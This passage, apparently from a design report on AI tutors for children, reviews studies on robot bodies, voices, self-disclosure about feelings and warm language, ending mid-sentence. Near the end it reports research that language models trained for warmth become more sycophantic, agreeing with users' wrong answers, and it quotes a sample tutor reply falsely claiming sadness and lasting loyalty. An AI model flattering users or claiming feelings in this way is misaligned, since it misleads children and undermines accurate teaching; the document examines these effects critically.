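Even the dancers scored above the 18 points expected from guessing on the picture test, so they knew some English. The three groups that had lessons did better than the dancers and did not differ reliably from one another. A rough calculation from the averages and spread of the scores suggests that the robot's true advantage over the tablet on the later translation test is unlikely to exceed about 1.3 words out of 34. This is fairly strong evidence against buying a robot to teach vocabulary this way.

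The study is weaker evidence against robots in general. Speech recognition did not work well enough on young children's voices, so most of the lesson had to take place on the tablet, and a hidden operator signalled to the robot when the child had spoken. Vogt and colleagues suggest that the robot may have distracted children from the tablet. The robot's gestures were also a problem, because NAO can only move the three fingers on each hand together and the children saw its hands from an awkward angle. A robot that could hold a conversation and handle real objects might make better use of its body.

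Other research on vocabulary supports the same conclusion. *L2 Vocabulary Teaching by Social Robots* summarises earlier studies in which robots did no better than human tutors or other devices, and sometimes did worse. *ELLA* (2026), a paper on a storytelling robot that uses generative AI, cites an experiment in which children aged four to six learned comparable amounts from a robot, an adult and a tablet, though they strongly preferred the robot.

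Langer, Wilson and colleagues (2026) also found that liking a robot and learning from it did not go together. Their study, *The influence of individual characteristics on children's learning with a social robot*, compared a robot with a human instructor. Each of 32 American children aged five to seven did two picture puzzles made of coloured shapes, one with each instructor, and both instructors ended with "I am so proud of you." A hidden operator controlled the small robot, called Misty, by choosing from 70 preset actions. The human instructor had trained for more than 30 hours to use only the robot's prompts and gestures, and to show about as much emotion as it did.

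| Measure | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish the puzzle | 3.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Share of the session spent looking at the instructor | 34% | 48% |
| Glances at another adult in the room, per minute | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Children who would choose this instructor next time | 7% | 93% |

The difference in puzzle times could easily be due to chance. Children rated the robot as friendlier, but no smarter or more trustworthy. They also looked at it for nearly half the session, which may show interest but left less time to look at the puzzle. Their glances at the other adult suggest they were less sure how to behave with the robot, which is a good reason to have an adult nearby during a child's first sessions.

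The experiment cannot show that a robot teaches as well as a person, because Langer and colleagues did not test what the children had learned. The human instructor also had to follow a robot's script. A good teacher would notice why a child was stuck and try something else. The script prevented this, which made the comparison fairer to the robot but less relevant to a school choosing between the two.

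Among teenagers, a physical body seems to add some early enjoyment at most. *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* (Ackermann, Henke and colleagues, 2025) studied 56 German secondary school students with an average age of nearly 18. For an hour they used Betty's Brain, a program in which students learn by teaching a computer character, while a robotic tutor offered hints. The tutor appeared only on screen for 29 students, and the other 27 also had a physical robot beside them. Some evidence suggested that students with the physical robot enjoyed the first half of the session more, but not the second. They did not see the tutor as more humanlike or make significantly more progress.

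Their average progress was slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.47. A study of 56 people would usually be too small to detect a real difference of that size, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit. Ackermann and colleagues also cite other studies in which physical robots did improve learning. Students who found the tutor more sociable made less progress, whether or not it had a body. This may be because a chatty tutor distracts people, or because students who were already struggling paid it more attention.

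### What a voice adds

A voice costs much less than a robot, and it is close to essential for children who cannot read yet. In the Dutch experiment, children learned as many words from a tablet with the robot's voice as from a robot with the same voice. But every group that had lessons heard a voice, so the experiment does not show how much the voice contributed to learning.

A voice alone does not seem to be enough to win a three-year-old's trust, because Brink and Wellman's sea urchins spoke the same way the robots did. Three-year-olds also do not need a voice to tell who is reliable, since those in the pointing experiment worked that out without speech. In Ackermann's study of teenagers, the on-screen tutor gave hints as text, while the physical robot spoke and gestured. Students rated the two about equally humanlike, but the body and the voice changed together, so the study cannot separate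 their effects.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the natural-sounding synthetic voices that current products can use. None of these experiments gave children the same lesson in a robotic voice and in a natural one, so findings about NAO's voice cannot show whether a natural voice would help or mislead them. A natural voice could be easier to understand, which would matter most in language lessons. Vogt and colleagues used a recording of a native English speaker to introduce each new English word before the robot repeated it. But a natural voice could also lead a child to think that a person is speaking, or to believe wrong answers more readily.

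A company could begin to fill this gap by testing its own product. It could give three groups of children the same script, read in a plainly synthetic voice, a natural adult voice or Ollie's bright, childlike one. It could then test what the children had learned, ask them who or what had been speaking, and count how often they accepted a deliberate mistake, which the tester would then correct. Until such results exist, a clear, calm voice is a sensible default, because clear pronunciation is useful in a lesson and there is no obvious reason to sound like an excited playmate.

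### What to choose at each age

These recommendations go somewhat beyond the evidence, which is thinnest for children between nine and fifteen. They are starting points for a designer or buyer, who should then look for signs that the choice was wrong.

| Age | Body and face | Voice | Signs that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | A simple character that responds to the child, with an adult present | Clear speech | The child ignores correct answers, or watches the character and not the activity |
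| 5–8 | A tablet, with a small character if children want one | Clear speech, with human recordings for a new language | Children look at the character during problems, or do just as well when it is hidden |
| 9–12 | No face, or an obviously drawn one | Text, with speech available | Children call the tutor weird or creepy, or cover it up |
| 13 and over | Text and diagrams | Speech on request | Enjoyment fades after the first sessions, or students chat with the tutor and make little progress |

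The most useful check is to remove the character for a while. For example, the company could hide Ollie in every second lesson for a month, keeping the voice and the teaching the same. If children get 70% of later fraction questions right after lessons with him and 71% after lessons without him, he is not helping them to learn. He might still be worth keeping if children choose to practise for longer when he is there, but the company should check that they spend the extra time on fractions. It should also ignore results from the first week or two, when any new character is likely to be popular.

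Nothing in this research suggests that an otter avatar would help the nine-year-old who added 1/2 and 1/4 understand the answer better than a diagram would. Official advice in England is also against avatars, which gives a company selling to schools there another reason to start without one.

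## Choosing what the tutor says about itself

A company that drops the otter still has to decide what its tutor will say when a child asks what it is. The answer can matter even if the machine looks the same. From about age seven and a half, children would rather learn a new word from a robot described as able to think than from an identical one described as able to feel. When children are told that a robot has no thoughts or feelings, they think it has much less of a mind and trust it a little less. This evidence comes from scripted or remote-controlled robots, some shown only in pictures, and not from chatbots that can answer whatever a child asks.

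### Identical robots with different minds

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies, with 287 American children aged six to nine, on which mental capacities matter to children. In the first two, children saw pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter described a thinking robot that could remember things and make choices, a feeling robot that could be happy or sad and knew nice from mean, and a bodily robot that could get hungry, tired or sick. The fourth could do none of these things. Children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

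The second study is the better guide, because the experimenter also spelled out what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. These were the average ratings from its 96 children:

| Question | Thinking | Feeling | Bodily | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
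| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| Would you want to be friends? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |

Children thought the robot with feelings was nicer, but they thought the thinking robot was smarter and were more eager to learn from it. They were equally willing to be friends with either robot.

From around age seven, children rated the thinking robot as smarter than the feeling robot but less nice. Ratings of the feeling robot's smartness fell by about a quarter of a point with each year of age, while the thinking robot's held steady. By nine and a half, children no longer reliably rated the feeling robot as smarter than the robot with no mental capacities.

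The third study tested whether these opinions affected children's choices. Half of its 96 children did a selective trust task in which they knew the robots' descriptions but not how accurate the robots had been. The researchers estimated that from age seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name for a new object over the feeling robot's at least 63% of the time, and this preference grew with age. The other children heard that the robots had donated stickers, toys or cookies for children who had none, and chose which robot's amount to copy. These children showed no preference between the thinking and feeling robots at any age.

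The sharing task is a weak test of social matters. Children never heard how much each robot had given, so they had little to go on except its description, and copying a donation is different from confiding in someone. Still, the feeling robot had no advantage even on a task about kindness. Across both tasks, children chose it over the bodily robot 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

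A tutor that teaches facts may therefore not gain epistemic trust by claiming to have feelings. The studies don't show that such claims reduce trust, because none of the robots could both think and feel, as Ollie appears to. Saying "I'm so proud of you" might not reduce trust in a tutor that already seems clever.

The ratings are also evidence against having a tutor describe itself only by what it lacks. Children were least keen to learn from the robot that couldn't do anything they could. A fractions tutor can truthfully say that it doesn't get sad, and also that it works out sums and gives hints.

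A tutor that admits specific limits may seem less like a child without seeming a worse teacher. The thinking robot's score for similarity to the child fell from 1.96 in the first study, which left out what the robots couldn't do, to 1.32 in the second. Children's wish to learn from it also fell, from 2.25 to 2.02. But their wish to learn from the robot with no mental capacities fell by about as much, from 1.27 to 0.99, though its description had not changed. Different children took part in the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

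### Explaining what a robot lacks

Children in those studies judged from only a picture and a description. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (2020), Dutch researchers van Straten, Peter and colleagues tried the harder task of changing children's minds about a robot while it entertained them. The 144 children, aged eight and nine, each spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot that chatted, mimed sports, told a story and danced.

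An experimenter broke in 14 times. With half of the children she talked about unrelated things, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. With the others she explained what the robot lacked. When it asked about a child's favourite colour, for example, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything. The robot said exactly the same things to both groups. Afterwards the children answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

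| Belief or feeling about the robot | Unrelated remarks | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| It can think, choose and have emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to it felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I can trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| It is a friend and I feel comfortable with it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the last was statistically reliable. The large drop in the first row is partly due to the questions, which asked about capacities the experimenter had just denied, so some children may have repeated what she said. But scores on a second scale with different wording also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22, so the explanations probably changed what children believed.

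They had much less effect on how children classified the robot, moving the average only from 5 to 6 on a nine-point scale from human to machine. Van Straten and colleagues concluded that children may not see a humanoid robot as more like a machine than a person, however often an adult says it is. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on voice assistants, suggests that children who grow up with talking devices may mean something different by "human" and "machine". If so, a child may learn very little from "I'm a machine" and more from "I don't get sad", which answers a question she might have.

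The fall in trust was measured mostly with questions about social trust, such as whether the robot was honest and whether it could keep a secret. The study didn't test whether children would believe fewer of the facts the robot told them, or learn less from it. If a child is slightly less willing to tell her maths program a secret, the program can probably still teach her just as well.

The children's closeness to the robot hardly changed. A child can know that a robot has no feelings and still enjoy its company, much as she can love a toy. The University of Amsterdam (2021) says in its summary of van Straten's thesis that children may become friendly with robots even if they understand that robots aren't alive.

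The result was different when the robot did the explaining. *Transparent robots* (2023), from the same university, describes an experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten. Some of them heard the robot say that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted it less and felt less close to it. The analysis suggests that both effects occurred at least partly because the children saw the robot as less humanlike.

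Sample size may explain why only the later experiment found a clear drop in closeness. The 2020 study also found slightly lower closeness, and with 72 children in each group it could easily have missed a true drop of a third of a point. Children may also be more put off when a friendly character says it has no feelings than when an adult sitting beside it says so. No experiment here compared the two speakers directly.

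Showing children how the robot worked had a narrower effect. In *The wizard and I* (2022), some of the 168 children aged seven to ten could see that a person was controlling their NAO robot. These children thought the robot was less independent and less humanlike than the others did, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much.

A company worried about losing children's trust may not gain any by having its tutor confide in them. *On sharing and caring* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 293 children aged seven to ten, who asked a NAO robot at a science museum questions such as "How old are you?" One version of the robot gave plain facts. The other confided weaknesses, such as that researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and sometimes added that it didn't usually talk about such things. Children noticed the difference, but they felt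 no closer to the confiding robot and trusted it no more. They also rated it as slightly worse at understanding their feelings.

Asking the children questions in return did raise trust and made the robot seem better at understanding their thoughts, though this may be partly because these conversations were longer. Even so, designers who want a child to feel understood have more reason to make the tutor ask about her work than talk about itself.

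### Why a disclosure can fail

Some attempts to present a robot as a machine have had almost no effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent or as a Machine*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) introduced a fluffy robot called Tega to 22 American children aged three to seven. An adult either called it the child's "new friend" and spoke to it directly, or called it "the robot" and "it". A hidden operator then made the robot chat and play a sorting game with the child.

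The introduction made no difference to what children said about Tega afterwards. Across both groups, 74% said it could think, 70% said it could be sad and 94% said it could be their friend. The researchers didn't measure trust.

The children's behaviour did differ in some ways. Those who had met a "friend" looked at Tega less during a picture task (34% of the time, versus 46% in the other group) but more during one turn of the sorting game (49% versus 20%). Six of the 11 parents in the "friend" group remarked that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and none in the other group did. With so few children and so many comparisons, the gaze results could be due to chance, especially as they point in opposite directions. The parents' remarks are more interesting, but nobody had asked every parent the same question about shyness.

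The machine introduction may have failed because it didn't include the fact that Tega couldn't think or feel. As with Alexa, a child can know that something is a computer and still think it has a mind. Van Straten and colleagues describe earlier research in which children still credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching someone program it. A line such as "This is a computer program" may therefore not change what a child believes about the program's feelings. Age may matter too, since Tega's players were younger than the Dutch children.

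A single statement may also be too little. The Dutch experimenter gave 14 explanations in 12 minutes and demonstrated some of them, for example by turning the robot around while it carried on talking with its back to the child. Nobody has tested whether three explanations would have worked as well. The children answered the questions straight after the session, so whether the effect of 14 lasts until the next day is also untested. A company should not assume that one sentence on a welcome screen will have a similar effect.

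The tutor's later behaviour can also undo a disclosure. Kory Westlund and colleagues expected the effect of their introduction to fade as children responded to how Tega behaved. The Dutch NAO was an easier case, because it never claimed truly human capacities. If Ollie says on Monday that he has no feelings and on Tuesday that he missed the girl, she has to decide which statement to believe, and the second is friendlier and more recent. Before writing a disclosure, a company should search its scripts and test conversations for lines that would contradict it.

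Some disclosures have gone out of date. The Dutch experimenter explained that the robot could say only what somebody had put into its computer beforehand. She demonstrated this by asking the child to answer a food question with something unexpected, such as pizza, to which the robot had no proper reply. A current chatbot would have a proper reply, so a child who heard the same explanation about it would soon find out that it was wrong and might reasonably doubt the rest of the disclosure. Van Straten and colleagues warned that what counts as transparent information may change as robots improve.

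Some laws now require chatbots to repeat that they aren't human, but even an accurate reminder can come at a bad moment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could make distress worse for people who are already isolated. Their argument is about chatbot users in general and is not a finding about children. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they want researchers to identify the best wording and study how reminders affect emotional dependence. Until that research is done, it seems sensible for a tutor to explain that it isn't human at the start and whenever a child asks, and not to interrupt an upset child with a standard notice.

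### Answering "Are you real? Do you get sad?"

Suppose a seven-year-old finishes her reading practice and asks the tutor, "Are you real? Do you get sad?" She may be wondering whether a person is typing the answers, whether the tutor is alive, or whether it is made up, like a cartoon character. She may also be worried that logging off will hurt it. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Is it true? | Will she understand it? |
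|---|---|---|
| "Of course I'm real! I get sad when you go." | There is no good evidence that the tutor feels sad | Yes, and she may well believe it |
| "No. I am an AI language model and do not possess emotions." | Mostly, but the program does exist, so "no" is misleading | Only in part, since "language model" and "possess" are hard words |
| "I'm a real computer program, but I'm not alive. I don't get sad when you go. I can help you read tricky words." | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Probably, because it uses short sentences and answers both questions |

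The first answer is the easiest to understand, so it is the most likely to mislead her. It could also make her feel guilty about stopping. The second was written for an adult. A seven-year-old may take "no" to mean that the tutor is only pretend, and still wonder whether the pretend character gets sad.

In the third answer, the tutor says what it is, denies having the particular feeling she asked about, and adds something it can do. This is close to the wording Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used in their second study, which listed what each robot with a mind could and couldn't do. The answer leaves out how the program works, which she didn't ask about. It can still sound kind without claiming to have feelings.

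"I don't get sad" gives a seven-year-old a more accurate picture overall than "I don't get sad the way you do," which she could easily hear as "I get sad in my own way." The shorter version is arguably too confident, because philosophers disagree about whether a computer could ever feel anything, and the longer one allows for that. If the child still seems worried, the tutor could add, "When you're away, I'm not waiting for you." This is true of an ordinary chatbot, which does nothing with her conversation until she sends another message.

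The wording should change with age. "I'm a talking computer, and I don't get sad" is enough for a four-year-old. A twelve-year-old can understand a reason: "I'm an AI program that learned from things people wrote. That's why I can talk about being sad, but it doesn't mean I feel it." This also answers the obvious follow-up question of how something without feelings can sound as though it has them.

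No experiment has compared these answers, so a company should try its own wording on children before releasing it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used a simple method that would work here. After each description, they asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could feel things in its heart, then corrected any wrong answer and asked again. They excluded only two children for repeatedly getting the same question wrong, so most six- to nine-year-olds can evidently follow such a description if someone corrects their mistakes.

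A child may repeat an answer without believing it, however, so a tester should ask again a few days later, after she has used the tutor more. If she then says the tutor gets sad because "it sounded sad when I got the word wrong", the company should change how the tutor responds to mistakes, since a longer disclaimer is unlikely to help.

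## Choosing how warmly the tutor speaks

A tutor can respond kindly to a mistake in at least four ways, and only two of them involve a claim about the tutor. For example, the girl learning fractions might try 1/2 + 1/4 again. This time she correctly changes 1/2 into 2/4, but she adds the bottom numbers as well as the top ones and gets 3/8.

| Kind of warmth | What the tutor might say | What would have to be true |
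|---|---|---|
| Patience | "Take as long as you like." | The program doesn't hurry her |
| Encouragement about the work | "You changed 1/2 into 2/4 correctly." | She did |
| Claimed emotion | "I'm so proud of you for trying." | The tutor feels pride |
| Promised loyalty | "I'll always be here for you." | The company never closes the service |

Adolescents tend to like a chatbot that claims to care about them, and so do many parents. But there is little evidence that such claims help children learn, and training a language model to sound warmer may make it less accurate. The better default is therefore a tutor that is patient and encouraging about the work but doesn't claim to care about the child. The evidence comes from written dialogues that adolescents read but took no part in, a small experiment with a scripted robot, and tests of language models that involved no children.

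### What adolescents and their parents preferred

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

One chatbot used a relational style, with affectionate, first-person language that promises continuing support. It told the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used a transparent style, which is supportive but informational and makes clear that the system has no feelings. It told the student "Many students feel similarly in these situations." The conversations were almost the same length, and participants read them in random order. Adolescents then chose the chatbot they would rather talk to, and parents chose one for their child.

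| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent chatbot | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Of all 284 adolescents, about 60% chose the relational chatbot, 12% chose the transparent one, and 10% wanted neither.

The comparison between adolescents and parents isn't quite fair, because the two groups saw different answer options. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". Parents saw the same names with descriptions added, one for a friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other for an honest "helper" chatbot. Some parents may have picked the helper because of the word "honest". Even so, more than half of the parents who expressed a view preferred the "best-friend" chatbot for their child.

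Adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The largest gap was in emotional closeness. The humanlike score is harder to interpret because it averages five items, including "communicates poorly" versus "communicates clearly", so a chatbot could score higher simply because it writes better. Only one of the five, "not aware" versus "aware", bears much on whether people attribute a mind to the chatbot. Trust was measured with a single item, from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", so the result doesn't separate epistemic trust from social trust.

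### Too many differences at once

Kim and colleagues describe conversational style as a key design lever for young people's safety. Their experiment shows that the combination of style features matters, but it can't show which of them matter, because the two chatbots differed in whether they disclosed having no feelings, whether they said "I", how informal they sounded and whether they promised support. The transparent chatbot also called itself "it", which is an unnatural way to talk to an upset twelve-year-old.

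The student's lines also differed. In the relational conversation, the student begins with "Today was awful" and later thanks the chatbot, while in the transparent one the student begins with "Today wasn't good" and never says thank you. Readers saw another young person respond more warmly to one chatbot than to the other, which could have influenced their ratings. The advice differed too. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group, but only the transparent one suggested explaining the problem calmly.

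These differences probably arose because Kim and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.5, write both conversations. They asked it for a "best friend" in one and a caring assistant that speaks in the third person in the other. They did not test a version that was informal and kind but didn't claim to care. Many adolescents may have just preferred natural speech to stiff speech, and they might have liked a friendly chatbot that claimed no feelings just as much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future studies vary narrower elements, such as particular promises.

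The participants also read the conversations rather than taking part in them. They spent a few minutes judging comfort that a chatbot gave to an imaginary student. They might feel differently if they were upset themselves, or if they had heard "I'm always here" every evening for a month. Neither conversation included a lesson, so the study provides no direct evidence about learning.

### Whether the two styles seemed equally helpful

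Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found both styles "similarly helpful", but their data may not support this. They rely on a statistical test that adjusted for background characteristics and narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.082). The unadjusted averages, 4.29 and 3.88, differ by 0.41 points, which is more than the gap in trust that the paper counts as a real difference. The finding matters because, if it is right, a company could drop the relational style without making its product seem less useful.

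The published figures are enough to check this. Each adolescent rated both chatbots, so the uncertainty in the gap depends partly on r, the correlation between the two ratings. With standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.14 and 284 adolescents, the standard error of the gap is:

√(1.04² + 1.14² − 2 × r × 1.04 × 1.14) ÷ √284

The standard error is largest when r is −1, meaning the adolescents who found one chatbot most helpful found the other least helpful. The first square root is then 1.04 + 1.14 = 2.18, and dividing by √284 (about 16.85) gives a standard error of 0.129. The gap of 0.41 is about 3.2 standard errors, and researchers usually treat anything above two as reliable. If the two ratings were unrelated (r = 0), the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors. So adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more helpful by more than two standard errors, even on the least favourable assumption.

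The adjusted test may have missed this because of how it handled characteristics such as age. Unless researchers first subtract the average age, a test of this kind estimates the gap for a child aged zero. That estimate is extremely uncertain when the data come from 11- to 15-year-olds. Another pair of results in the paper fits this explanation. The gaps for closeness and humanlikeness were almost the same size, at 0.79 and 0.73, but the closeness test, which apparently made no adjustment, gave a far stronger result (F = 94, where a higher F means a clearer difference) than the adjusted test for humanlikeness (F = 5).

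The trust result also looks more reliable than Kim and colleagues suggest. They don't list it among the effects that held up after adjusting for adolescents' AI use and diagnoses, but the gap is 2.4 standard errors under the same worst-case calculation.

A company that replaces a relational chatbot with one like the transparent version should therefore expect young people to find it somewhat less helpful. This is a drawback because children may stop using a tutor that they think isn't helping. The advice isn't necessarily worse, though, and a better-written transparent version might seem just as helpful.

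### Who preferred the relational style

Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot tended to have weaker relationships and more anxiety. These measures have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population. Parents answered the questions about family relationships, and adolescents reported their own anxiety and stress.

| Measure | Chose relational | Chose transparent |
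|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |

Parents also reported that adolescents who chose the relational chatbot had poorer friendships than those who liked both equally. Chatbot preference was not reliably linked to depression, and the stress result weakened in further checks.

The adolescents who chose the relational chatbot were about as anxious as the average young person. The groups differed because the 35 or so who chose the transparent chatbot were calmer than average. The choice of chatbot accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and in family relationships, so a company couldn't use it to identify vulnerable children. A single survey also can't show whether anxiety leads young people to prefer the relational one.

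The result still matters for product testing, because a company that tries out "I'll always be here for you" on a group of confident children with supportive families will probably underestimate how strongly the line appeals to other children. It would take studies lasting months to find out whether that appeal turns into emotional dependence.

### Whether a warmer tutor teaches better

The best-known evidence that friendliness can hinder learning comes from *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015). The researchers taught British children aged seven and eight about prime numbers, which were new to all of them. Some had the lesson from a touchscreen alone, while others had the same lesson from a NAO robot sitting across the screen from them. In the tests, children sorted 12 numbers into "prime" and "not prime", so guessing would give a score of about 6.

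| Group | Children | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen only | 11 | 5.91 | 7.36 | 1.45 |
| "Asocial" robot | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.18 |
| "Social" robot | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.34 |

Only the children with the asocial robot made a statistically significant gain, so Kennedy and colleagues concluded that social behaviour can harm learning. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the groups differ. The asocial robot's advantage over the social one was 0.84 of a number, with a standard error of about 1.2 by a rough calculation from the published results, so it could easily be due to chance. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that two or three children doing unusually well or badly could have changed which results were significant.

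The experiment also provides little evidence about warm language. The social robot looked at the child, used the child's name, gestured at sensible moments and gave extra practice on what the child had found hard. The asocial robot avoided the child's gaze, repeated the same few phrases and sometimes waved in the middle of a sentence. Neither robot was designed to claim feelings or promise loyalty.

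While the worked examples were on the screen, children looked at the social robot for 27 seconds in each minute and at the asocial one for 17. This left the social robot's pupils less time to look at the task, as happened with the robot that helped children do puzzles. The experimenters had told all the children that the robot was a teacher, but only 17% of the social robot's pupils said it was like one, compared with 64% of the asocial robot's. Whether children thought the robot was like a teacher had almost no connection with how much they learned.

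Later work from the same laboratory suggests the opposite. In *Higher Nonverbal Immediacy Leads to Greater Learning Gains in Child-Robot Tutoring Interactions*, Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues again used a robot to teach prime numbers. Children learned more when the robot showed more nonverbal immediacy, which is behaviour, such as eye contact and gestures, that makes a speaker seem closer. Kennedy (2017) reviewed this research in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children* and concluded that such behaviour tends to help, but that adding more of it isn't enough because the cues have to fit together. The 2015 experiment therefore justifies checking whether a tutor's behaviour distracts children, but it doesn't give much reason to make the tutor cold.

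*When Warmth Hurts Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a newer experiment that varied an AI tutor's sociability, or friendliness, and its agency, in four combinations. Agency usually means acting on one's own initiative. Sociability helped people remember what they had learned, and agency helped them apply it to new problems, but combining the two made them worse at applying it. The conference abstract doesn't include the number of participants, whether they were children or adults, definitions of the two qualities, or effect sizes, so it is too early to design a children's product around this result.

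The difference between remembering an answer and applying a method matters when testing a tutor. A girl who remembers that 1/2 + 1/4 is 3/4 may not know how to add 1/3 and 1/6. If a company tests only the sums that the tutor has already explained, it could conclude that a sociable tutor works well even if children can't apply the method to new ones.

An experiment with college students gives some support to plain encouragement. In *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), students answered 15 multiple-choice biology questions. Some heard a voice say "You're doing great!" after a correct answer and "Keep going" after a wrong one. Some also saw a talking man on the screen. The spoken encouragement made students more engaged, while the on-screen man slightly lowered their transfer scores. Students who had both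 were the most motivated, but they did not perform better. Measuring engagement or motivation is therefore a poor substitute for testing learning, even when the encouragement makes no claim about feelings.

None of these experiments compared the same lesson with and without "I'm proud of you" or "I'll always be here." The case for leaving those lines out is that they have no known benefit, not that they have been shown to reduce learning. Leaving them out also fits with children's preference for learning from a robot that thinks over one that feels.

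### Whether warmth makes a language model less accurate

Training a language model to sound warmer can also change its answers, whereas a scripted robot gives the same facts however friendly its script is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this with five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had another model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, the five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

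The final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives these differences on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Just the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11 |
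| The question and a remark about feeling sad | 11.9 |

The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was lower. The second row measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and adds "I think the answer is London." Children often write to a tutor in a similar way, as in "I'm rubbish at this, I think it's 3/8," which combines a wrong answer with an unhappy remark.

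Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on a test of school maths problems. That is mildly reassuring for a fractions tutor, but the test problems didn't include sad remarks or wrong guesses.

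Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the fine-tuning itself causes much of the damage. They added a control that the earlier study lacked, by training models on ChatGPT conversations with the original tone left alone. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged across their three models:

| Questions | Before training | Trained with tone unchanged | Trained with warm replies |
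|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

On these questions, the warm replies did no more harm on average than the ordinary ones. This seriously challenges the claim that warmth reduces accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. If fine-tuning alone had caused them, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Training on short, direct replies may have helped the cold models answer factual questions, which made up for other damage. Size may also matter. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one whose score fell on a general knowledge test. The effect of warmth on larger models is still unsettled.

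The evidence on sycophancy is harder to dismiss. Shi and colleagues' three models sided with the user more than 90% of the time even before the extra training, so warmth had little room to increase their sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also reports a link, using a different kind of test in which 13 open models played characters with different personalities. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, although one model showed a moderate trend in the opposite direction.

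Ibrahim told PsyPost that a warm reply "isn't a signal of reliability" and that developers should approach personality training more deliberately, but she doesn't conclude that companies should make chatbots colder. A sensible first step for a tutoring company is to set the tone in the model's instructions rather than retrain the model for warmth. The instructions still need testing. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm instructions, its score on school maths problems fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, its score stayed within about a point of the original. But a small Llama model's maths score rose from 39% to 65% with warm instructions, perhaps because the longer instructions also helped it to reason.

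Shi and colleagues found no wording that got rid of sycophancy. Even with the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini was sycophantic in 89% of test cases. All these models are weaker than the best ones now available, so the exact figures won't apply to a new product. A company should run the same comparison on its own model, and include questions in which a discouraged child suggests a wrong answer.

### Rewriting one reply

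After getting 3/8, the girl types "Wrong again. I'm so stupid." A relational version of Ollie might reply:

> "Oh no, I hate seeing you sad! You're so clever, and 3/8 was really close. I'll always be here for you, no matter what."

This sounds kind, but it doesn't help her with the sum. It is also inaccurate, since 3/8 is only half of the correct answer. Here is a version that keeps the patience and the encouragement about her work:

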